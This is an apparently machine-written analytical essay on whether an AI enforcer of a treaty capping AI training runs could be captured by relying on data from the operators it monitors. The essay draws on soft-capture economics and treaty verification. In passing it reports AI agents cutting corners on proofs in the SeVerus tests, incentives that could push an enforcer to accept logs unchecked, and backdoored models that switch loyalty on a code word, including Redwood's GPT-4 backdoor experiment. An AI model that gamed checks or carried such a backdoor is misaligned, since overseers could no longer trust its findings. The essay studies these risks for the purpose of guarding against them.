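# Information dependence on monitored parties as a route to the capture of AI enforcers

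## Capture, information and AI enforcers

Regulatory capture is a lasting shift in how an agency enforces its rules, away from its creators' purpose and towards the interests of the firms it regulates. One long-standing explanation is that regulators depend on those firms for information. The firms keep the records, employ most of the people who understand the machinery, and control who can enter their sites. The same worry applies to the newer idea that governments might one day give an AI system the authority to enforce a few rules on states and companies. Such a system would have no use for a bribe or a job in industry, but it would still need to find out what the states and companies were doing, and much of that information would have to come from them.

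An AI enforcer can be captured even if its goals are exactly right and its instructions never change. Suppose a rule forbids some activity above a limit. To apply the rule, the enforcer must determine how much of the activity took place. If it relies on what the monitored parties choose to tell it, the rule can stay the same for decades while the enforcer's findings drift in those parties' favor, and it can come to serve the parties it polices.

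### Routes to capture

The two classic accounts of capture describe rather different things. One is associated with the political scientist Marver Bernstein, who gave a chapter of *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) to the life cycle of regulatory commissions. In this account, an agency sets out to tame an industry but comes to see things the industry's way as it ages. Writers on capture have often quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney thought that the older such a commission grew, the more inclined it would be to "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that this was a forecast by a possibly interested man, not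 evidence that the commission did what he expected. Bernstein himself wrote in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that the claim that industries capture their regulators had gained credence partly by repetition, and that in-depth studies were rare.

In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) raised a more basic objection, that nobody had explained why an agency would give way to the firms it regulated and not to their customers, who also care about the outcome. Information dependence is one possible mechanism, since the firms have the information the agency needs and the customers mostly do not.

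The economist George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, located the problem earlier, when the rules are written. He argued that an industry acquires regulation by giving political parties votes and resources in exchange for subsidies, fixed prices or protection from new competitors. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though writers on capture cite him constantly. If Stigler is right, the statute itself often serves the industry before enforcement begins. If states write a weak limit into a treaty because their companies lobbied for it, the problem is political, and an AI system that faithfully applies the limit has not itself been captured.

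For an enforcer, capture means a lasting shift of enforcement towards the interests of the parties it monitors and away from the purpose its principal set. The principal is whoever the enforcer acts for, such as a legislature or the members of a treaty. Carpenter and Moss use a stricter definition, which also requires that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. They have good reason, because observers tend to allege capture whenever an industry benefits from a rule. But a test of intent would exclude cases in which firms hand over the information they have, in the form that suits them, with no plan to shift enforcement. Without that test, a claim of capture depends more on showing what the principal wanted and that enforcement moved away from it.

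Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. On that view, some capture of an AI enforcer would not be enough reason to scrap it.

Most of the routes by which an industry can capture its enforcer involve influencing people. Tai (2016), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, lists contacts with regulators, the revolving door between agency and industry, and the threat of a court challenge. The economist John Kay adds plain corruption and, more subtly, officials' knowledge that they can expect better-paid work in the industry if it likes them. That pull would be strong in AI. Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on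 frontier AI. All of these routes depend on an official having a bank account, a career or a fear of dismissal. Money and pressure could still influence the people who train, fund or maintain an AI system, or who can switch it off, but that would be the familiar problem of influence over humans.

Kay thinks the most common form of capture is honest, because every agency depends on the businesses it regulates for information, and even a well-meaning official comes to see issues much as their managers do. Wagner (2010) writes in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that capture through information "flourishes even when agency officials are determined to resist". Her main case is rule-making at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where well-financed groups can overwhelm overstretched staff with technical comments that the staff must by law consider. She describes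 an excess of information, but an enforcer may just as easily have too little. Part of Kay's account rests on human traits, such as a liking for the agreeable people one deals with every day. It is not obvious that an AI enforcer would share these traits, but it would still need the information.

### What monitored parties supply

Information dependence is an enforcer's reliance on monitored parties (the states or firms whose compliance it checks) for data, for the interpretation of data, or for the access it needs to check either. In practice, a monitored party such as a chemical plant supplies four things. The first is raw data, such as readings from a sensor in the chimney. The second is interpretation, as when the plant's engineers explain that a spike in the readings came from restarting a furnace. The third is access, both physical (somebody unlocks the gate) and legal (the company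 consents to a search or contests it). The fourth, which the plant often supplies, is the baseline, the figures for normal operation against which the inspector judges current ones.

Baselines are easy to overlook. A false baseline can make later, accurate readings look acceptable without creating any discrepancy that would prompt a check, whereas a false reading may be detected because it conflicts with another reading.

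The obvious counterweight is independent evidence, whose production the monitored party does not control. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for one kind of such evidence. A draft AI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website defines the term to include satellite, aerial, cyber and signals collection, and thermal imagery. Much of the disagreement about AI enforcers is about how far such evidence could replace what the parties supply.

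### An AI enforcer and a treaty on training runs

An AI enforcer is an AI system with delegated authority to check compliance with a narrow set of rules and to act on breaches. None exists. Software that flags a suspicious transaction for an official is not an AI enforcer, because the official decides what to do. The closest concept in the literature is the AI-run institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) describe in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argue that people could then build institutions that pursue a chosen goal faithfully for a very long time. One example they give is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They argue that this would be feasible, but do not predict that anyone will do it. With no AI enforcer to study, the evidence on capture comes mostly from analogies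 with pollution control, arms inspection, bank supervision and the present oversight of AI developers.

A treaty that caps the size of AI training runs is a convenient example because real drafts exist. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, explains why AI rules might target computing power. Frontier models need it, and the data centres that provide it are large physical facilities, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). The treaty's authorities would have to approve and monitor each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft leaves verification to a technical body and the member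 states. Suppose the members instead gave the job to an AI enforcer that reads power and chip-use logs sent by data centres in their territory and can order a facility to stop.

The enforcer would rely heavily on the operator's logs, because a rough calculation shows that a breach could fit inside a building that satellites might miss. If one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, about what a well-run Nvidia H100 achieves, a thousand of them perform 4 × 10^17 and reach the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 such chips with a power draw of 10 megawatts, so a thousand would draw about one megawatt. It also reports that satellites reliably detect only facilities above 10 megawatts.

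The raw data in this case are the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal that data-centre operators keep a registry of how they use their chips. The operators themselves would record a transcript of each training run, along with copies of the model saved during training and everything else needed to repeat the run.

A power log needs interpretation because it records how much energy the chips used but not what they computed. Six weeks at full power in the thousand-chip facility comes to roughly 1.5 × 10^24 operations, which could be one banned run, two permitted runs of half the size, or six weeks of answering customers' queries. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The operator knows which of these it is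 serving, and has a legitimate reason to disclose little about intelligence or military work.

Access means getting people and instruments into the data centre. The *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes inspectors who count chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras. All of this requires entry, and therefore a tighter agreement among the participants. An AI enforcer would presumably need people to install and service its sensors, and the host state's permission for that work.

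The main baseline is the declaration, a monitored party's own formal statement of what it has and does. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under a treaty's control through declarations that states make when they join. If a state owns 100,000 chips and declares 90,000, every later check will use the lower figure as its baseline, and the logs from the declared chips will match the inventory year after year. Outside counts are still too coarse to reveal a gap of that size. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search would do better.

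### Deception and capture

A monitored party deceives an enforcer when it causes the enforcer to believe something false about a particular case. For example, an operator might carry out one run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations and log it as two unrelated runs of half that size. The enforcer passes both. It has been deceived but not captured, because the way it enforces has not changed, and it would still order the facility to stop if a whistleblower reported the true size of the run.

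Repeated deception becomes capture once it consistently skews outcomes and the enforcer does not correct itself. This can happen simply because the same trick keeps working. If enough operators split their runs on paper, the effective cap is well above the treaty's 10^24. The problem is worse if the enforcer learns what ordinary activity looks like from the logs it has accepted. After a few thousand split runs, back-to-back training on the same chips would no longer raise an alarm. Honest reporting would then not correct the error, because even if an operator reported that the second run started from the model the first one produced, the enforcer would still count two runs.

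Capture can also happen without deception. Operators might argue, from accurate data, that further training of a finished model is routine maintenance and should not count towards the cap, and an enforcer with nobody else to ask might adopt their reading. This would be capture only if the reading defeated what the treaty's members wanted, which can be hard to judge from outside. Tai makes the same distinction for ordinary regulation, where a decision that pleases an industry may still be the one the public would want.

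### Four views

Few writers seem to have asked whether an AI enforcer in particular would be captured through relying on information from the parties it monitors, so the four main answers have to be drawn from work on regulators, AI-run institutions and treaty verification, much of it written without such a system in mind. One view is that this reliance captures any enforcer, human or machine, because passing on what the monitored parties supply takes less work than gathering new evidence (some economists call this "soft capture"). A more hopeful view is that a capable AI enforcer would escape the dependence because it could easily watch the parties itself, and its designers could guard against drift in its goals, as Finnveden and colleagues argue of AI-run institutions generally. Others would expect an AI enforcer to depend on its sources more than officials do, because it has fewer ways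 to check the inputs it receives. Some writers on regulation consider reliance on regulated parties mostly useful, since those parties know the most and an enforcer that shut them out would do its job worse.

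## The view that reliance on supplied information captures any enforcer

On the most pessimistic of the four views, capture requires only that good information takes the enforcer some effort or resources to obtain and that the enforcer's principal cannot tell good information from bad. Both conditions could hold for a machine, since neither depends on human weakness. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, makes an informal version of the argument about well-meaning human officials, much as Kay does.

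### Soft capture

*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) presents a formal model of how capture could happen without bribes or threats. A political principal, such as a government, buys a service from a firm, such as an electricity network. The firm knows whether its cost per unit is low or high. The principal knows only the odds, so it appoints a regulator to find out more.

A principal who does not know a firm's costs has to pay more than one who does. To be sure that a high-cost firm will accept the contract, the principal has to cover high costs, and a low-cost firm can then pretend to be a high-cost one and keep the difference. The principal can prevent this only by paying the low-cost firm as much as it would gain by pretending. Economists call this gain an information rent, which is what a party earns because others do not know what it knows.

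The regulator's job is to shrink that rent. At a cost m, it can produce a signal, in effect a report that the firm's costs are low or high. The report is right with probability μR, which is above one half but may be well below one. The principal pays the regulator m for a report. The principal can see that a report exists but cannot check its accuracy, so it cannot make the regulator's pay depend on accuracy.

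Now suppose that the firm can produce its own report for nothing, but that this report is right with a lower probability, μF. It might be a consultant's study, or data collected by a method that suits the firm. If the regulator submits the firm's report as its own, it collects m and spends nothing. The firm also gains, because the principal knows less about the firm's costs and has to leave it a larger rent. Neither side has to promise the other anything. Agrell and Gautier call this soft capture, and contrast it with older models in which the firm had to bribe the regulator to keep quiet.

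Noise in the firm's report is enough to raise the rent, even if the report does not favour the firm. Agrell and Gautier often describe the report as biased, but in their equations it is only noisier than the regulator's, and it is wrong about low-cost firms as often as about high-cost ones.

In the model, the principal has to go on paying m although nobody spends it. Any information reduces a low-cost firm's rent, so the firm would prefer to supply none. It supplies a poor report only because, if it supplied nothing, the regulator could afford to produce a good one. The better the regulator's own report would be, the better the firm's report must be to keep the regulator from producing it. Agrell and Gautier conclude that a regulator needs real expertise even if it never uses it.

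Their examples come from ordinary regulation. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on industry consultants, who put the cost of compliance at $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. OSHA had few people to spare for its own estimates, and from 1971 to 2004 its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100 while the workforce it covered doubled to 115 million. In Sweden, the government asked the energy regulator to write rules on the quality of electricity supply, and in 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme written by the industry association. Parliament later pressed for independent rules, but the regulator's 2005 proposal borrowed the scheme's structure and compensation amounts.

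These cases are consistent with the model, but they don't test it. The Swedish regulator may have copied the industry's scheme because it was good. Agrell and Gautier themselves ask for more empirical work, and some scholars doubt that capture of any sort is as common as its theorists suppose.

### A worked example

Suppose q units of the service are worth 10q − q²/2 to the principal, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The firm's cost is 2 or 4 per unit, with equal probability. A principal that knew the cost would buy until the next unit was worth only what it cost to make, which means 8 units from a low-cost firm and 6 from a high-cost one.

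A principal that does not know the firm's cost does best to let the firm choose between two contracts. One is for 8 units and suits a low-cost firm, and the other pays 4 per unit for a smaller quantity and suits a high-cost firm. A low-cost firm that took the second contract would make a profit of 2 on every unit, so the principal has to add that total profit to the payment in the first contract as a rent. It can reduce the rent by putting fewer units in the high-cost contract, but then it buys too little if the firm's costs are high. The principal cuts this quantity more when it thinks low costs are more likely. If p is the probability it assigns to low costs, the best quantity for the high-cost contract is 6 − 2p/(1 − p).

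With no report, p is 0.5, the quantity is 4 and a low-cost firm's rent is 8.

Suppose the regulator's report is right 70% of the time (μR = 0.7). After a report of low costs, p rises to 0.7, the quantity falls to 1.33 and the rent is 2.67. After a report of high costs, p is 0.3, the quantity is 5.14 and the rent is 10.29. A low-cost firm faces the first outcome with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, so its expected rent is 4.95.

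The regulator may instead pass on the firm's report, which is right only 55% of the time (μF = 0.55). If the principal mistakes it for the regulator's own work, it chooses the same two quantities as before, but a low-cost firm now benefits from a mistaken report, and earns the rent of 10.29, with probability 0.45. Its expected rent rises to 6.10. If the principal knows how poor the report is, it hardly adjusts the contract in response to the report (the quantities are 3.56 and 4.36), and the expected rent is 7.84.

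| What the principal receives | Low-cost firm's expected rent | Principal's expected surplus before paying m |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own report | 4.95 | 20.76 |
| The firm's report, mistaken for the regulator's | 6.10 | 19.40 |
| The firm's report, known to be poor | 7.84 | 20.04 |
| No report | 8.00 | 20.00 |

The principal does worst when it trusts a captured regulator. It ends up with less than it would have with no regulator, even before it pays m, because it makes drastic cuts based on a report that is little more accurate than a coin toss. Carpenter and Moss would call this strong capture, their term for cases where the public would be better off without the regulation. A principal that knows the report is poor avoids this loss, but the report is then worth only 0.04 to it. The firm profits from the principal's ignorance and does not need to deceive anyone, since its rent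 is higher when the principal knows the report is poor than when the principal trusts it.

A principal that suspects soft capture could dismiss the regulator or discount its reports. It could also pay for accuracy, but that is expensive. In the model, the firm's choice of contract eventually reveals its true cost, so the principal could pay the regulator a bonus whenever its report proves right. Doing the work itself raises the regulator's chance of being right from 55% to 70%, so the bonus must be at least m/0.15, or about 6.7 times m, to cover the cost of the work, m. The regulator would earn this bonus 70% of the time, making its expected pay about 4.7 times m. A low-cost firm would also now be willing to pay up to 1.14 (the difference between 6.10 and 4.95) for the regulator to use the firm's report instead, and the bonus would have to be large enough to outweigh that payment.

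For this reason, Agrell and Gautier find that a sensible principal will sometimes tolerate soft capture. For example, if the firm's report is right 65% of the time and m is 0.3, tolerating capture leaves the principal with 20.10 after paying the regulator, compared with 20.00 if it has no regulator and less than 17 if it pays the bonus.

### Whether an AI enforcer would want to save the cost

In the treaty that caps training runs, the members are the principal, and the hidden fact is how much computation an operator's run has used. The operator's logs are the free report. The cost m covers the power sensors, site visits and computing needed to check the logs independently, including by repeating part of a training run. The members would see a finding that a data centre had complied, but most of them could not tell whether it rested on these checks or only on the logs.

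The fit is loose. Treaty members do not buy anything from the operator, and nothing like the choice of contract reveals the truth to them afterwards. That makes accuracy harder to reward, because someone must first find out what happened to know whether a report was correct. Other differences favour the AI enforcer. The bonus would not have to outbid a bribe, and its size would not matter much because a reward in training, unlike a salary, takes almost nothing from the principal. The members could also keep a complete record of what the enforcer did, which would show whether it had ordered a site visit, though not whether the inspectors had looked at the right machines.

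The weakest step in the argument is the motive. Agrell and Gautier's regulator passes on the firm's report because it keeps the money it saves. An AI enforcer cannot keep the savings for itself. If it did not care about cost, it would gather its own evidence every time and soft capture would never start. The pessimistic view therefore needs another reason for a machine to economise, which could be a budget, a quota or a badly chosen training reward.

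Suppose the treaty covers 1,000 data centres and its members pay for 100 inspections a year. Even an enforcer that cared only about the cap would have to judge the other 900 centres from their logs, however well it chose which 100 to inspect. The effect on the members depends largely on how they weigh the findings. If they treat the 900 findings based on logs as weak evidence, nobody has misled them, but if they give all 1,000 findings the same weight, they are in the position of the principal in the example who trusts a captured regulator.

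An AI enforcer's own thinking would come out of the same budget. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a chain of AI agents that pass work along, with a fixed allowance of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) at each step. Adding a verifier at a step leaves fewer tokens for the work. In that model, a check is worthwhile only if it prevents more failures than the agent would have prevented by using the same tokens on the task. Computing may get much cheaper, but an enforcer with many cases would still have to choose where to use it.

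A quota has a similar effect because it limits the enforcer's time. If the treaty requires a ruling on every declared run within two days, and a site visit takes a week to arrange, the enforcer will base its rulings on the logs.

A training reward could give an enforcer a motive to accept supplied information unchecked, even when it has plenty of money and time. Suppose developers give the enforcer one point for each case it closes. Closing a case takes one hour if it accepts the logs and ten hours if it checks them, so in ten hours it can earn ten points by accepting or one point by checking. The developers might add a penalty for mistakes. If 5% of the accepted logs are false and the developers discover a tenth of those, the enforcer would be penalized on average once in every 200 cases it accepts. The penalty would then have to exceed 180 points before checking earned more than accepting.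 If the developers discovered every false log, a penalty just over 18 points would be enough. The reward fails mainly because the developers seldom learn that a log was false, and the same condition makes soft capture possible among human regulators.

No one has run such an experiment on an enforcer, but there is some evidence that AI agents take shortcuts when they have nothing personal to gain. *SeVerus* (2026) tested two agents, Sol and Luna, on proving that software written in the Rust language was correct, with a budget of $5 per attempt. A separate program checked for cheating, such as relying on an intermediate result without proving it, and flagged shortcuts in 13% of Sol's attempts and 24% of Luna's. Tight budgets do not seem to be the whole explanation. Luna's tokens were about 18 times cheaper than Sol's, so the same budget bought far more of them, yet Luna took more shortcuts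 and often stopped early for no good reason.

Somewhat reassuringly, the agents in the same experiment usually went back and did the work once the checker had flagged a shortcut. In 67 of Sol's 72 flagged attempts and 101 of Luna's 138, they replaced every shortcut with a full proof. But a program can check a mathematical proof completely and easily. A treaty member that reads that a data centre has complied has no such checker, and would have little need for the enforcer if it did.

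Researchers are also studying how to make agents more careful with money. *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether agents can estimate what a task will cost and recognise when it has become impossible. Agents that stop doomed attempts early save tokens, but they also abandon some attempts that would have succeeded. This habit could be especially harmful in an enforcer, because the inquiries that look most expensive and least promising will often be the ones where the operator has hidden something well.

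So soft capture could happen to an AI enforcer, but the motive would come from the people who fund and train it. A generous budget, no quota and a reward for accuracy would remove most of that motive. Treaty members may not be willing to pay for all this, though, especially after several years of the enforcer finding nothing wrong.

### Control through an excess of information

Soft capture works because an enforcer does not look for better information. Wagner describes a nearly opposite process, which she calls information capture. A company can win by submitting so many technical comments that it wears out its opponents, without having to persuade them. Companies may do this deliberately, but Wagner thinks it can also happen unintentionally, because US administrative law rewards people for submitting too much.

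US law encourages companies to overload agencies with information. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, sets no limit on the length, number or technicality of the comments that an agency must consider. A court may throw out a rule if the agency left an important comment unanswered. Courts also generally refuse to hear an objection unless the challenger raised it, in specific terms, while the agency was taking comments. A company's lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to raise every conceivable objection in detail, and the company does not pay for the time officials spend reading it. Other parts of the legal system are much stricter. Appeal courts, for example, limit the length of a brief and even the size of the type.

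Agencies respond by writing too much themselves. The Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but courts have rejected rules because the agency explained too little, and Wagner found no case in which a court rejected one because the explanation was too long or too hard to follow. Most courts defer to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on technical matters, but the agency cannot know which judges it will get, so it prepares for the strictest. In one major case it wrote thousands of pages on hundreds of issues.

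All this drives out the groups that might have challenged the industry's account. Wagner's main example is a 1994 rule on toxic air pollution from chemical plants, which took the EPA three and a half years and involved more than a hundred significant disputes. Two public-interest representatives and four groups of state regulators tried to follow them all. Eighteen days after publishing the final rule, the agency reopened a key issue and received another sixty formal communications. An industry then petitioned it to reconsider the whole rule, and the final revision came out at the end of 1996. The rule treated emissions from storage tanks leniently without explaining why. Wagner infers that the critics could not keep up, and that the agency gave way on points where the industry could claim to know more. Environmental groups may have made this worse by demanding that the agency meet its legal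 deadline, since the quickest way to finish a rule is to concede the remaining technical complaints.

A treaty could easily recreate these incentives. States would probably insist that operators be able to contest a shutdown order, and the treaty might let an operator overturn the order if the enforcer had failed to answer an objection. Suppose an operator files 400 technical objections to the enforcer's power readings. An AI enforcer might read them all in minutes, but if each objection takes half a day of testing at the site to resolve, and one team does the tests one after another, the work would take 200 days. The thousand-chip data centre described earlier could reach the cap in 29 days. Human judges or treaty members who heard the appeal would also have to understand the result, and rival states or campaigners who might have spotted an error could give up long before then.

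Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, accepts most of Wagner's diagnosis but thinks that agencies are less helpless than she suggests. Learner, who runs an environmental law organisation and has taken part in such proceedings, points out that trial judges routinely control the flow of information with orders that narrow the issues and limit what the parties can demand from each other. He thinks agencies could do more of the same. He also objects to treating an agency as an umpire between competing groups, when its job is to protect the public. Finally, he has seen well-funded opponents of an industry come from unexpected places. For example, gas companies and owners of nuclear plants have supported stricter pollution rules for coal plants because they compete with coal.

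Information capture is therefore weaker evidence than soft capture that any enforcer will succumb. It depends on particular legal rules, and a treaty's drafters could choose different ones. They could limit the length of filings, require operators to rank their objections, or keep a shutdown order in force while the enforcer considers an appeal. But the operators' home states would help draft those rules and might want generous rights for their own companies.

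### Complexity and capacity

In complex fields, giving an enforcer more capacity to gather its own evidence and judge what others send it may not counter either mechanism. The political scientist Nolan McCarty examines why in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm properly understands what different policies would do. The agency cannot easily develop expertise and learns only by watching how the firm regulates itself. McCarty's main result is that the more complex the policy, the more the outcome favours the firm.

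A further result suggests that an incorruptible enforcer might not solve the problem. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns to impose policies the firm dislikes. The agency then has less to learn from. As Wallach explains in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, an earlier version of McCarty's argument implies that a legislature might prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry. By the same logic, an AI enforcer that pursued the treaty's purpose without compromise might receive worse records than a more accommodating one, even if the treaty required operators to keep records, because it would be harder to require that the records be informative.

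Complexity can also make an enforcer less willing to admit what it does not know. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models banks that look for arguments against stricter regulation. Weak banks, which most need supervision, have more trouble finding good arguments, but a sophisticated bank can more easily produce one that the regulator does not understand. Admitting this would damage the regulator's reputation, so it approves the bank instead. This mechanism starts from a human weakness, the fear of looking incompetent, but an AI enforcer might behave in the same way if its training had rewarded confident verdicts and penalised answers such as "I cannot tell". If the developers noticed this tendency, it would be easier to correct than an official's fear.

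Wallach doubts two of the assumptions behind McCarty's results: that an agency could learn the true effects of a policy if it spent enough, and that firms fully understand the harm they may do to society. The second looks especially doubtful for frontier AI, where developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. When an enforcer has to judge whether a model is dangerous, the developer might not know either. The developer could still influence the judgment, but it would have less of an advantage than the fully informed firms McCarty assumes.

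A narrow rule avoids much of this difficulty. An enforcer can apply a cap on computation without understanding what the finished model can do or what harm it might cause. It has to count operations, which is a simple task to define, although the operator knows the count better than anyone. Harder questions arise in borderline cases, for instance when an operator joins several data centres together for one run, or trains a small model on the output of a large one and argues that only the small model's training counts. Unless the members settled such questions themselves, in the treaty or afterwards, the enforcer would have to rely on the operators' interpretations of the rule.

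Increasing an enforcer's capacity is also only one option. McCarty's chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) begins with the argument over bank reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks or separate their businesses, while opponents of intervention wanted to leave the industry's structure alone. The US Congress compromised in the Dodd-Frank Act, which kept the industry's basic structure and strengthened the agencies that watched it. Adding an AI enforcer to the existing AI industry would be a similar compromise. The more drastic alternative would be to change what the enforcer has to watch, for example by requiring all large clusters of chips to sit in a small number of designated sites. That would directly make independent evidence easier to gather, but states would have to agree to it before the enforcer started work.

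## The view that a capable AI enforcer would escape the dependence

Optimists can accept the model of soft capture and still expect an AI enforcer to avoid capture. If capable AI made independent evidence almost effortless to gather, an enforcer would gain little by relying on what operators chose to tell it.

Much of the case for this view comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue only that faithful AI-run institutions are feasible. They concede that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably adopt the goals its designers intend. Their discussion of surveillance also assumes an institution with no military or economic rival. A treaty body would be far weaker, so some of their arguments apply to an AI enforcer better than others.

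### Cheap reading, expertise and surveillance

An AI system would handle the volume of filings that wore out the EPA's critics much more easily. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman suggested that a watchdog with advanced AI could check a billion claims. The enforcer's critics might gain even more than the enforcer, since cheap AI would let a small campaign group read and answer every filing. But operators would have the same tools, and could write objections as fast as the enforcer could read them. Shulman also warns that abundant AI labour would let people build much more thorough and consistent propaganda for positions that few experts would defend.

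Expertise would also become easier to get. People take years to learn how a data centre's machinery works, but software can be copied in moments. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman argues that skills would therefore not limit how fast an automated company could grow. Similarly, once one copy of an enforcer understood data centres' power systems, a thousand copies could. Shulman thinks physical machinery would limit the company's growth instead. It would probably limit an enforcer too, because an enforcer needs sensors in buildings and people or robots to install them.

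Finnveden and colleagues give a rough estimate of the cost of AI surveillance. In 2022, renting eight Nvidia A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and together the chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. The price of computing has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. They conclude that a dominant institution could assign a human-level AI to watch each person constantly and still use only a small part of the economy's output. At $10 an hour, watching one data centre around the clock for a year would cost $87,600, about the salary of one junior international weapons inspector. Watching all 1,000 data centres in the earlier example would cost about $88 million.

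That figure covers only the watcher's thinking. The dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in* can put its instruments anywhere because nobody is strong enough to refuse. A treaty enforcer would have only the access its members granted, however efficient its thinking became. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that an AI system may struggle to watch a much more capable one because it may not understand what that system is doing. Their institution could solve this by banning AI more capable than its own. An enforcer of a treaty on training runs would watch the companies that build the most capable systems, and it might well run on an older one.

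### Differently briefed copies

Unlike any human agency, an AI enforcer could judge the same case several times without remembering its earlier judgments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution facing an important decision could start many copies of its original AI system and give each a different summary of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could advise on how to brief one another, then discuss the case and compare their conclusions.

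The enforcer could use several copies of itself to assess the operators' argument that further training of a finished model is routine maintenance. One copy might read the argument first, another might start with the treaty, and a third might see only the power readings and the treaty. If only the first copy concludes that the training is maintenance, the operators' framing may have swayed it. When the copies cannot settle a disagreement, Finnveden and colleagues would have the institution choose an option that may not be the best but is certainly not catastrophic. For instance, the enforcer could pause the run until inspectors had visited.

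Fresh copies would also help with the slow drift that Bernstein described in ageing commissions, which cannot restore their staff to the attitudes of the founding year. A copy restored to its original state would still find back-to-back training on the same chips suspicious, no matter how many split runs the enforcer had accepted.

These methods work best against errors that differ from copy to copy. Finnveden and colleagues propose a majority vote among copies with slightly different backgrounds to remove drift that is effectively random. If each copy has a 20% chance of misjudging a case and the errors are independent, a majority of nine copies will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But suppose that 5% of logs are false and convincing enough to fool every copy. A single copy will then be wrong in about 24% of cases and the majority in about 7%, and adding more copies cannot bring the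 rate below 5%.

Finnveden and colleagues designed their proposal to keep an institution's goals stable, so it does little about false evidence. It could do more if the copies drew on different sources. One copy might read the operator's logs, another the electricity company's meter and a third the satellite images. Disagreement between the copies would then reveal conflicting evidence and show the enforcer where to send an inspector. However, someone other than the operator would have to produce the meter readings and satellite images.

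### AI inspectors that rivals could each trust

Treaty members might fear that one of them had captured the enforcer by influencing the people who built it. Shulman proposes that each party train its own AI system or have people it trusts audit one. He has in mind mainly AI advisers to politicians and voters. If developers from rival political camps each trained a model to make accurate predictions, and used tools that read a model's internal workings to find its real predictions, he thinks those predictions would match. He compares this to scientists of every religion concluding that dinosaurs existed. A voter who could not follow the technical details could still be impressed that models built by opponents gave the same answer.

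The United States and China could each run its own enforcer on the same evidence, and treat a breach as established when both systems found one. That would make it much harder for either government to bias the findings in its favour, but it would not improve the evidence. Two unbiased systems that read the same false log would probably both find that the data centre had complied, and their agreement might make the finding look more reliable than it was.

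Shulman thinks such trust would be fairly easy to arrange once everyone had mature AI technology, but he describes two harder cases that could arise sooner. In the first, one state is far behind another in AI. It cannot build an equally good system, and the leader may refuse to hand over its own because that system is the source of its bargaining power. In the second, an AI system has a hidden backdoor, such as a code word that makes it switch loyalties. Shulman points out that Russia and China cannot reliably find every flaw in software like Windows, and in 2024 he thought it very difficult to be sure that another country's AI system had no backdoor. Even the source code and a full history of the system's development might not be enough, although more records would give a saboteur more chances to make mistakes.

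Shulman does see a partial way around the gap. Checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so a weaker model may be able to cross-examine an untrusted stronger one. The stronger model would have to follow rules that make lying difficult, such as stating its hypotheses before an experiment and remaining consistent under questioning. He mentions an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to insert backdoors into computer programs while the researchers tested ways to get correct programs from it without the backdoors. They made some progress but did not stop every backdoor.

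Cross-examination could help an enforcer that had weaker AI than the operators it monitored. The treaty could require each operator to file a plan before each run, stating the run's purpose, its length and the model it would start from. An operator that wanted to present one long run as two short ones would have to invent two purposes in advance and keep its answers consistent through months of questions.

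*Treaty-Following AI* explores a more ambitious idea, in which a state's own AI agents would refuse any instruction that broke a designated treaty. If operators ran their data centres with such agents, the agents might refuse to start a banned run or falsify its log. This depends on solving technical and legal problems that, according to the article, remain open. Other states would also need a way to confirm that the agents really were treaty-following, which brings back the problem of hidden backdoors.

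### When staying silent does not pay

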